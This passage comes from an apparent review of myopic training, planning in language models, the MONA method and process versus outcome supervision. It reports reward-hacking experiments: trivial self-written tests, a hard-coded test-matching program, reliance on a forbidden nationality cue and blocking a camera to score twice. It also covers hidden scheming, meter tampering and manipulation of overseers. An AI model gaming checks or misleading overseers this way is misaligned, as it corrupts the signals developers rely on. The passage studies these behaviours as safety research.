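Multi-token prediction is a less drastic change. During training, the model predicts several future tokens at each position, but in use it still writes one at a time. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent on puzzles with two paths. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the end of the path. The second layer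 can then look up the node before the end.

The gains vary widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4 to 87.5 percent. On Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), the most elaborate version of the method raised the score on planning how to rearrange blocks from 77.9 to 85.7 percent with the largest training set.

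Multi-token prediction is roughly the opposite of myopic training because it directly rewards each position for information about later tokens. Huang and colleagues note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use it. A developer who adopted myopic training would therefore compete with models whose training rewards looking ahead more than GPT-2's did.

Some of the lost capability could probably be recovered. The myopia gap is fundamental for a fixed architecture and dataset, but a developer can change either one. In the task with the sines, a network with a large enough second layer could compute all ten sines when it needed them, although it would repeat the same work at many positions. A developer could also train on text that includes the intermediate steps. If "3 × 12 = 36" appears in the text, computing the product helps predict the next token, so myopic training rewards it.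 Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable by next-token prediction when the training text includes every step. The myopia gap therefore generally looks like an engineering gap, though closing it may take more computation and better data.

### Planning a rhyme

Large language models sometimes prepare for words they have not yet written. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a carrot and ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that tend to represent a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written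 any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed some features or the model does not always plan.

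Similar experiments on other models gave mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts, but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three models, but Qwen and Llama evidently didn't use that information and relied on the last word of the first line instead.

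*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. How common planning seems depends partly on how it is defined. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. When Qwen3-14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" leads it to write "an" instead of "a". The smallest Qwen models always wrote "a". In couplets, the Qwen models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

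These studies examined finished models, so they don't show which part of the training produced the plans. Myopic training would reward the "accountant" representation, because it helps with the very next token. The "rabbit" features look more like pre-caching, but they may also have helped the model choose the first words of the line. In Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues found that features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to a simple forecast of future tokens than features with immediate effects did. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Rhyme planning shows that large models can look ahead, but it doesn't show how much of this ability myopic training would remove.

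### Short-sighted training and long-range goals

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer because they would be easier to understand. If everything a network computes at a token serves the next prediction, a researcher has fewer purposes to consider. The multiplication experiment suggests that myopic models may also be unable to use meaningless filler tokens for hidden computation. That could matter for monitoring, since Hanna and Ameisen warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that read its output.

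But myopic training only removes the reward for using the computation at one token to prepare for predictions at later tokens. It still rewards looking ahead when that improves the current prediction. The policy network of the chess engine Leela, for example, processes future moves to choose the current one. A language model predicting what an ambitious person will write next may also need to represent that person's long-range plans.

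Features that are useful only later can also survive this training, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every token. A network that learns to multiply to predict "36" may also do the multiplication earlier, at "eggs". Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. In one of their toy tasks, myopic models represented information that they would need only later, but did so less reliably when early and late positions had separate parameters.

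Myopic training would not change the electricity company's planner. If a language model like it predicts every training token as well as possible, no change to its parameters would improve its current predictions, so it exactly meets Wu and colleagues' definition of a myopic model. Neither ordinary nor myopic training rewards the model for what it would do after release. Both select it for accurate predictions, and both would leave its goal in place. Myopic training may make such a goal less likely to arise, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

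The restriction therefore still allows malign systems, as a ban on explicit search does. It also covers only the stage of training where developers apply it. If they later reward the model for whole answers, they again give its early tokens credit for what happens afterward. To keep that stage short-sighted too, they would have to limit which later results count towards the reward.

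## Training on an overseer's approval instead of later results

Most useful actions bring benefits later, so an agent that writes software or runs a warehouse would learn little from training that counts only immediate results. It would not learn to draw up a plan, for example. A developer can encourage foresight without training on later results by having an overseer rate each action for how much it is likely to help in the long run. The overseer gives this rating, called approval, without seeing what the action leads to. Approval replaces outcome reward, which depends on what happened, such as a passed test or a won game. The drawback is that the agent learns only plans that somebody recognized as promising in advance.

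### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which are not always the best. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions.

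Christiano thought this worthwhile partly because mistakes in ratings should do less damage than mistakes in a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes a careless assistant but does not aggressively pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wants. To raise the limit on Arthur's decisions, Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and overseer and strengthening both together.

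The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh rates the detour at 0.999 whether or not the bridge will collapse, just below a safe crossing, Arthur takes the detour.

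Approval is also harder to collect than outcomes. There is far more data about the effects of actions than about which actions a particular person approves of. A job with 200 steps needs one outcome check at the end, but 200 judgements if the overseer rates every step. Christiano proposed that the overseer review only a small share of actions, and that the agent choose each action as if it might be reviewed. If the overseer reviewed 1 percent of actions, the job would need two judgements.

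### One good plan in a hundred

Suppose an agent has 100 plans for cutting a warehouse's electricity use. Only one works, but they all look equally good to the overseer. An agent guided only by approval has a 1 percent chance of picking the plan that works. An agent that learns by trial and error can try each plan in turn and check the meter, so it finds the working plan within 100 tries, and after about 50 on average.

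More computing power would not help the first agent. Even if it worked out which plan would succeed, its training would give it no reason to prefer that plan unless it could explain the difference to the overseer.

Now suppose that nine of the other plans slow the meter down instead of saving electricity. Trial and error finds these fakes as easily as the working plan, because they all produce a low reading. If the agent stops at the first low reading, it has a 10 percent chance of choosing the working plan and a 90 percent chance of choosing a fake. An agent trained on approval still has a 1 percent chance of choosing the working plan, and it has a 9 percent chance of choosing a fake. When no plan tampered with the meter, the restriction to approval lowered the chance of real success by 99 percentage points. Now it lowers that chance by only 9 points, and it lowers the chance of a fake by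 81 points. If one of the fakes produced a lower reading than the working plan, an agent that tried every plan and kept the one with the lowest reading would always choose a fake.

### Two objectives

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method for agents built on language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The Google DeepMind team wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. For example, an agent could slow the meter and then wait for the next reading.

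In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …].

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

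*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program is the share of those tests that the program passes. Thorough tests earn 0.9 at the first step and lead to a program that earns 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 1. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards and favours the trivial tests, which total 1.8 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, so it favours the thorough tests. The overseer does not need to know that trivial tests are part of a hack, as long as it rates them slightly lower.

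Farquhar and colleagues expressed this as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they end at the immediate reward and the approval. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to set up a later reward, such as by slowing the meter today to get a better reading tomorrow.

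An agent trained on approval still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action. It may also take the first step of a hack because that step looks good for other reasons, and then benefit from it later. Farquhar and colleagues could not rule this out mathematically, though they thought it much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. The theorem also does not cover goals the agent picked up in some other way. For example, the electricity company's planner would collect approval for accurate forecasts while it waited for the checks to stop.

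### What perfect approval would recover

Short-sighted training need not reduce capability if the approval is good enough. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval for each action equals the reward that the best possible policy would later earn. The agent then only has to compare actions, because the overseer has already worked out their consequences.

They also proved a more modest result for an overseer who is an imperfect expert. Suppose approval equals the reward the expert would expect to earn by taking over after the agent's action. MONA then does at least as well as the expert. For example, if she would expect to earn 6 points after her usual move and 8 after an unusual one, an agent that imitates her makes the usual move, while MONA makes the unusual one. MONA makes this one-step improvement on the expert at every decision.

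Both theorems measure success by the reward function, even if that function is flawed. If the reward comes from the meter, the best possible policy may be to slow the meter, and an overseer giving ideal approval would endorse that. The theorems do show that the loss comes from the overseer's limited foresight, not from short-sighted training itself.

A developer can also make up for weak foresight by lengthening the optimization horizon, which is the number of future steps whose rewards influence how an action is trained. With a horizon of five steps, the agent optimizes its rewards over those steps plus the overseer's approval of where it ends up. Limiting the horizon differs from lowering γ. When γ is 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 12 percent of its value, but with a five-step horizon it doesn't count directly. It may still have some indirect influence, because later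 steps within the horizon have their own horizons that reach further ahead.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunities for hacks, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues built a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly at the third step.

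The length of each step also matters. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's developers, recommended the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which people could not recover. For example, instead of letting a research agent work for a day and grading the result, a developer might stop it after an hour and judge whether its approach is good.

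### Where the approval comes from

The overseer's estimate can depend heavily on actual results or not at all. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | They reject plans that they could not carry out |
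| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | They reject plans whose value they cannot foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward | The agent may steer them into completing a hack without noticing |
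| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can exploit any flaw in the reward that the simulator reproduces |
| Has the agent finish the real task and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | The method is now ordinary training |

Approaches lower in the table generally produce higher measured reward but weaker protection. The team expected that predicting the usefulness of the agent's action would often be the right choice, because people can judge many plans they could not have devised or carried out. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

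### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

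With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but much too easy. In a typical case Lindner described to Filan, the only test is that an empty list should give zero, and the program returns zero for every input. These agents earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards but had higher true performance, and this held across ten runs of each method. Comparing the methods by measured reward would therefore make the MONA agents look less capable, even though they were better at programming.

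The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it could already solve such problems and training would otherwise have had little to improve. The result also depends on how the grader judged tests. Filan asked why an agent trained with MONA would avoid easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought the grader probably favoured more thorough tests without being told to, much as a person would. The team did not try a grader that looked only at correctness, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the grader rates the first step of a hack as highly as honest work.

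MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. The agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, but that depends on keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

The second task was to accept or reject invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The agent first rewrote the application to leave nationality out, then made its decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent came to depend on nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only that entry. The MONA agent's performance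 did not change. Its score stopped at about the best level possible without the forbidden information, so the only reward it lost was reward that the developers didn't want it to earn.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the game ends when a camera detects this. If the agent blocks the camera's view, it can push both boxes in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. For example, an intended solution that took 10 steps would earn 0.9 points, while a hack that took 30 would earn 1.7.

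The approval in this task came from the exact long-term value of each move under a policy that behaves as intended, with varying amounts of random noise added. Without noise, an agent that looked one step ahead solved the task properly, and longer horizons led to the hack. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to solve the task but too short for it to discover the hack. A developer working on a real task would not know where that range lies, or whether it exists.

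In another experiment, the team started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the behavior. This suggests that MONA's success on the grid did not depend on the agent failing to find the hack.

### Why simulated outcomes brought hacking back

Basing approval on a simulation can be unsafe even if the agent being trained has no part in the later steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried such a simulation in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a separate model that was no longer learning made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval of the rewriting. The agent soon learned to rewrite applications so that the other model's decisions depended on nationality.

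Suppose two versions of a summary look equally good to a person, but the other model makes the right decision 70 percent of the time from the first and 90 percent from the second. Approval based on appearance would rate them equally, while approval based on the simulated decision would favour the second, even if it raises the score by using the forbidden information. The agent still optimizes one step at a time, but the approval it gets for the first step now reflects the later reward.

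A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who want to forecast the reward correctly would bid up the price of any action that leads to a hack, even if they knew the developers would object. Approval protects against hacking only if it depends on whether the plan makes sense to someone the developers trust.

This restriction causes the capability loss. The overseer may commission research or take weeks to think, but must not use the results of the agent's action. In the warehouse example, that rules out the only evidence that distinguishes the working plan from the other 99.

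### Replacing perfect approval with a learned overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could calculate perfect approval, but a real developer would have to use people or a model trained to predict their ratings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests several imperfect overseers. The table includes the best result with a learned overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Solved the task as intended |
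|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the original team's published data and did not repeat the full training, so they confirm only what those data show. The figures for the learned overseer come from a new experiment.

Intended behaviour was 88 percentage points lower with a learned overseer than with perfect approval. However, the learned overseer's figures come from a single run of 1,536 training steps, about 0.15 percent of the roughly one million in the original runs, and the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. This is weak evidence of a lasting gap, because more training might have closed it. It is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage a plan that involves blocking a camera first.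 Heath acknowledges both problems.

The learned overseer was also very simple. One statistical model estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the difference between the two was the reward. The best run trained these models on only 512 examples. The second model needed examples that someone had already identified as hacking. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can identify the hacking, so a harder and more relevant test would use an overseer trained without examples of the hack.

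### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like this would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised the people who would have had to approve it.

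David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in 2025 that human judgement limits an agent's performance when people judge its actions before anyone has seen the consequences. They reasoned that the agent can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They proposed rewarding agents for measured consequences in the world instead. Byrnes expects this plan to produce an AI that cooperates only while doing so benefits it.

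Silver and Sutton are right that a fixed overseer puts a ceiling on the agent's performance. The warehouse example proves this without any assumption about computational difficulty. But the ceiling depends on the overseer's ability to recognize a good action, which may be much greater than their ability to think of one. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent, although he would never have come up with it. He expects that an agent trained on such judgements could become a much better researcher than he is, and better still with more able judges. He doesn't claim that it would match an agent trained successfully on a perfect measure of results.

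Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought Move 37 was a poor example of the ceiling. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he returned he thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it. The commentators found it unusual but not absurd. A weaker player would probably have rated it badly, but a panel of the best players might have rated it fairly after discussing it. Some opening moves that later programs discovered are better examples. They look wrong until one has followed the play for about ten more moves, though even that is a small part of a game of about 200 moves.

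He proposed an experiment that would measure the ceiling directly. A developer would train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgements of positions as the approval signal, and see how far the program's strength rose above the amateur's. Varying the amateur's strength, or letting the amateur look a few moves ahead, would show how much of the lost strength a better overseer recovers. Lindner thought this was feasible with open-source versions of AlphaGo.

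Go is unusual, however, because its rules define winning exactly and the program cannot fake a win. A developer can safely use outcome reward there and would gain nothing from MONA. Other tasks have no usable outcomes. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by staff of the research organization Ought, gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. If a policy's result takes 30 years to appear, even a developer who is free to train on outcomes has to use somebody's prediction instead, so a developer who trains on approval loses little. The loss from using approval should be largest on tasks whose results arrive quickly and are hard to predict. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how easily an agent could fake those results.

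### The case against short-sighted training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training gives up a great deal for no clear benefit in safety. An overseer who rates actions in advance has to foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use. With outcome reward, people need only recognize a good result, and the agent works out which of its actions produced it. People can judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training it to make that move.

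He also showed that the difference between the two kinds of training is smaller than it looks. For any approval function *M*, there is a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal under ordinary training:

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose an overseer gives 10 to the right action at each of three steps and 4 to a wrong one, and γ is 1. The right actions then earn rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and a wrong action at the first step earns 4 − 10 = −6. An agent that adds up these rewards prefers the same actions as one that looks only at the approval. So if the approval reflects long-term consequences, an agent may have to reason about those consequences to earn it, and short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking.

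Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted this last point. He also agreed that approval would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly, but he argued that they usually can't and that errors in approval do less harm. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best way to earn reward. Under approval, the same plan would succeed only if the overseer approved of each step. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go in circles because that earned points, and argued that a person watching would not have approved of the turns.

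Ngo was not convinced that overseers would be so reliable. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that only persuades someone who reads the whole book. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may persuade the overseer, who then rates the first paragraph more highly. If the prediction is too vague to persuade the overseer, predictions like it may also be too vague for overseeing other projects, such as building a rocket, where the overseer has to know which nuts and bolts will be needed months later.

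Filan put this argument to Lindner, who agreed that such a manipulative policy could earn the highest possible approval but thought training was unlikely to arrive at it, because the early steps would have to look good to the overseer before the agent had gained anything from manipulation. Filan thought the danger was greatest when the overseer has moderate insight. An overseer who doesn't foresee the benefits of a hack won't reward the agent for preparing it, and one who understands the hack will disapprove. An overseer with moderate insight might correctly expect a new business to make large profits but not see that the profits will come from something shady.

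Lindner's reply makes manipulation look less likely, but it doesn't help with the practical details. Ngo's objection about capability still holds unless the overseer can see far enough ahead. Shah expected methods for strengthening overseers to provide that foresight, keeping the overseer more knowledgeable than the agent throughout training. Ngo thought that even then it would be easier to look at what had happened than to predict it. He preferred to add some myopic supervision to training that otherwise uses outcomes.

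Ngo also suggested a compromise in which the overseer rates each action separately after the task ends. If the agent sends an email, the overseer can read the answer before deciding whether sending it was a good idea. This recovers much of the information lost when the overseer rates actions before seeing their results, but he acknowledged that it gives the agent more opportunity to manipulate the rating. An agent that had slowed the electricity meter would get credit for its fake savings, as it would with ordinary training.

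Byrnes had examined an earlier version of the proposal, called "process-based supervision", and later described his assessment as somewhat sceptical. He found MONA very similar to it, and possibly identical. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he identifies three essential features of the earlier version: developers isolate the AI from the outside world while it is thinking, train it myopically, and don't expect the method to be a complete solution to safety. Developers may therefore need other precautions against internal optimizers with goals of their own, and any capability lost to those precautions adds to the capability lost by training on approval.

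The name has become ambiguous because many developers now use it for grading the steps of a model's reasoning while still optimizing the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues found that adding ratings for individual steps does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Their ordinary agents received the same ratings as the MONA agents and still hacked, because later rewards could outweigh the ratings.

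### Should developers use MONA now?

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the AI systems of early 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify giving up good strategies that people don't understand. They recommended improving monitoring and detection of reward hacking first. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is already close to MONA, because rewards from later turns of the conversation don't affect the training of earlier replies. The advice therefore mainly concerns agents that take many steps.

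The reasons for the advice were always temporary. They still hold for an agent whose mistakes do little harm and whose hacks its developers can detect, but not for one that has access to important systems or has learned to do undesired things unnoticed. The researchers gave the example of a programming agent that leaves out error checks to make its code run faster. If nobody traces the resulting failures to the agent's training, monitoring won't fix the problem, and training with MONA might produce better software as well as safer behaviour. Lindner said in the 2025 interview with Filan that a near-term performance benefit was entirely plausible.

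A developer who wanted to switch to this method today would have little evidence about what they would lose by it. The published experiments with language models have only two steps, and the experiments with more steps take place on a tiny grid. Lindner said the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations, but the models available at the time explored too poorly to learn from longer tasks. Producing approval also takes a lot of resources, and he thought this would probably outweigh the computation saved by ignoring later rewards, although in some experiments MONA needed less data because it guided the agent to good first steps. The team expected a developer's first attempt to go badly without practice in constructing approval, so they wanted developers to start practicing before anyone depended on the method.

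## Rewarding reasoning steps or rewarding final answers

Developers have already graded individual steps on a large scale in language models' written solutions to mathematics problems. Process supervision grades every step of a solution, while outcome supervision grades only the final answer. With process supervision, developers usually train the model on the total of the step grades, which they don't do with MONA. When people decide the grades, both process supervision and MONA favour reasoning that somebody accepts.

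Suppose a shop receives 3 crates of 12 eggs and 4 eggs break. One model calculates 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 4 = 32. Another writes 3 × 12 = 34 and 34 − 2 = 32. Outcome supervision gives both solutions full marks, while process supervision rejects the second at its first step. A third model writes 3 × 12 = 34, corrects this to 36 and also reaches 32. Outcome supervision gives it full marks too, but a strict step grader would mark it down for its first line.

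### Step grades computed from outcomes

For process supervision to limit a model to reasoning the overseer endorses, the overseer must judge the steps. Developers can instead compute step grades from final answers. They have a model finish the same solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, then compare the success rates. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed from before the step and 80 of 100 from after it, the step's grade is the difference, 0.2, which is called its advantage.

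Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that training on advantages has the same best policy as training on outcomes, whichever policy finishes the solutions. Suppose a solution can start with method A or method B, and the finishing policy picks each half the time. With A, it succeeds 50 percent of the time whatever it does next. With B, it succeeds 30 percent of the time on average, but 60 percent if it picks the better continuation. Its overall success rate is 40 percent. Choosing A raises that to 50 percent, an advantage of 0.1, and the second step adds nothing. Choosing B lowers it to 30 percent, an advantage of −0.1, but the better continuation adds 0.3, for a total of 0.2, so the advantages correctly favour B.

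Grading each step by the chance of success after it would favour A, with a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 against 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Jia and colleagues proved that this simpler grading can train the wrong behaviour.

Rewarding steps by their advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, so it has the same faults, much as simulated outcomes did in MONA's loan task. Grading steps this way does not restrict the model to reasoning that people endorse.

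*AutoPSV* (2024) grades reasoning steps using a model, called a verifier, that was trained only on whether final answers were right. The verifier estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in a right answer. If this estimate falls too far after a step, the method labels that step a mistake. These grades also come from outcomes, even though they apply to individual steps.

### What step feedback improved

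*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. The last column shows how often human raters found at least one wrong step in a solution with the right answer.

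| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
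| Human-written solutions, then scores from a reward model trained on step labels | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Human-written solutions count as process supervision here because they show every step. Models that learned from them gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than models that learned from final answers, but their reasoning was faulty much less often. The figures for reasoning are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4 percent reasoning error rate would be 2.1 percent if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8 percent if one rater was enough.

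The fifth row shows that a model can learn fairly sound reasoning from a reward model trained only on answers. The reward model's predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. In school arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

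*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which something similar must happen in a verifier that writes out its thoughts before judging a solution. It proves that these thoughts must contain information about the individual steps if the verifier cannot guess the verdict without thinking, training makes its verdicts accurate, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The third condition fails when a model often reaches right answers by wrong reasoning, which is when step grades would be most useful.

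At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested step labels on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps rated 98 percent each scored about 82 percent. Choosing among many solutions to each problem, it picked a right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

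These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained all the small models on the same solutions, which the large step-trained model labelled in place of humans. The small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer labels at every amount of data.

Neither study found that grading steps reduced capability. Grading steps did take more human work, because a program could check the answers but people had to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They used it only to choose among existing solutions, which can exploit a reward model's weaknesses, though much less than long training would.

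### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach and rewarded final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic without first showing it any worked solutions. The model was rewarded, according to fixed rules, when its answer matched the correct one or its code passed tests. The only other reward was for using the required format.

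For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. Each solution's score was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same score, so a wrong step in a successful solution gets as much credit as the step that corrected it. If all 16 solutions are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

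During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions grew longer, and it checked its own work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek had suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these problems because it had found that they led to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek reported that in its early attempts to reward steps, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

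*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that a model would not learn to correct itself if step rewards controlled its reasoning too closely. This is plausible for a grader like the one Lightman and colleagues used. That grader would give the third egg solution a low score because of its first line, even though the model fixed the mistake. A different grader could reward the correction, so not every kind of process supervision has this problem.

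DeepSeek's results show that rewarding final answers can produce a strong reasoner without grading its reasoning steps. They are weaker evidence that grading steps is harmful. The company rejected learned reward models for both answers and steps, so it was mainly contrasting fixed rules with learned graders. It had a reliable rule for checking answers but none for checking steps.

### Combining the two, and grading proofs

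Companies seldom publish full training details for their strongest models, but several publications from 2026 combine the two kinds of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes outcome rewards as easy to produce and scale where a program can check answers, although they do not show which step caused a failure. Step rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) is meant to add step grades to DeepSeek's training algorithm while keeping the reliability of the answer check. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) sets up a comparison of mixtures in which step grades make up 90, 50 or 10 percent of the reward.

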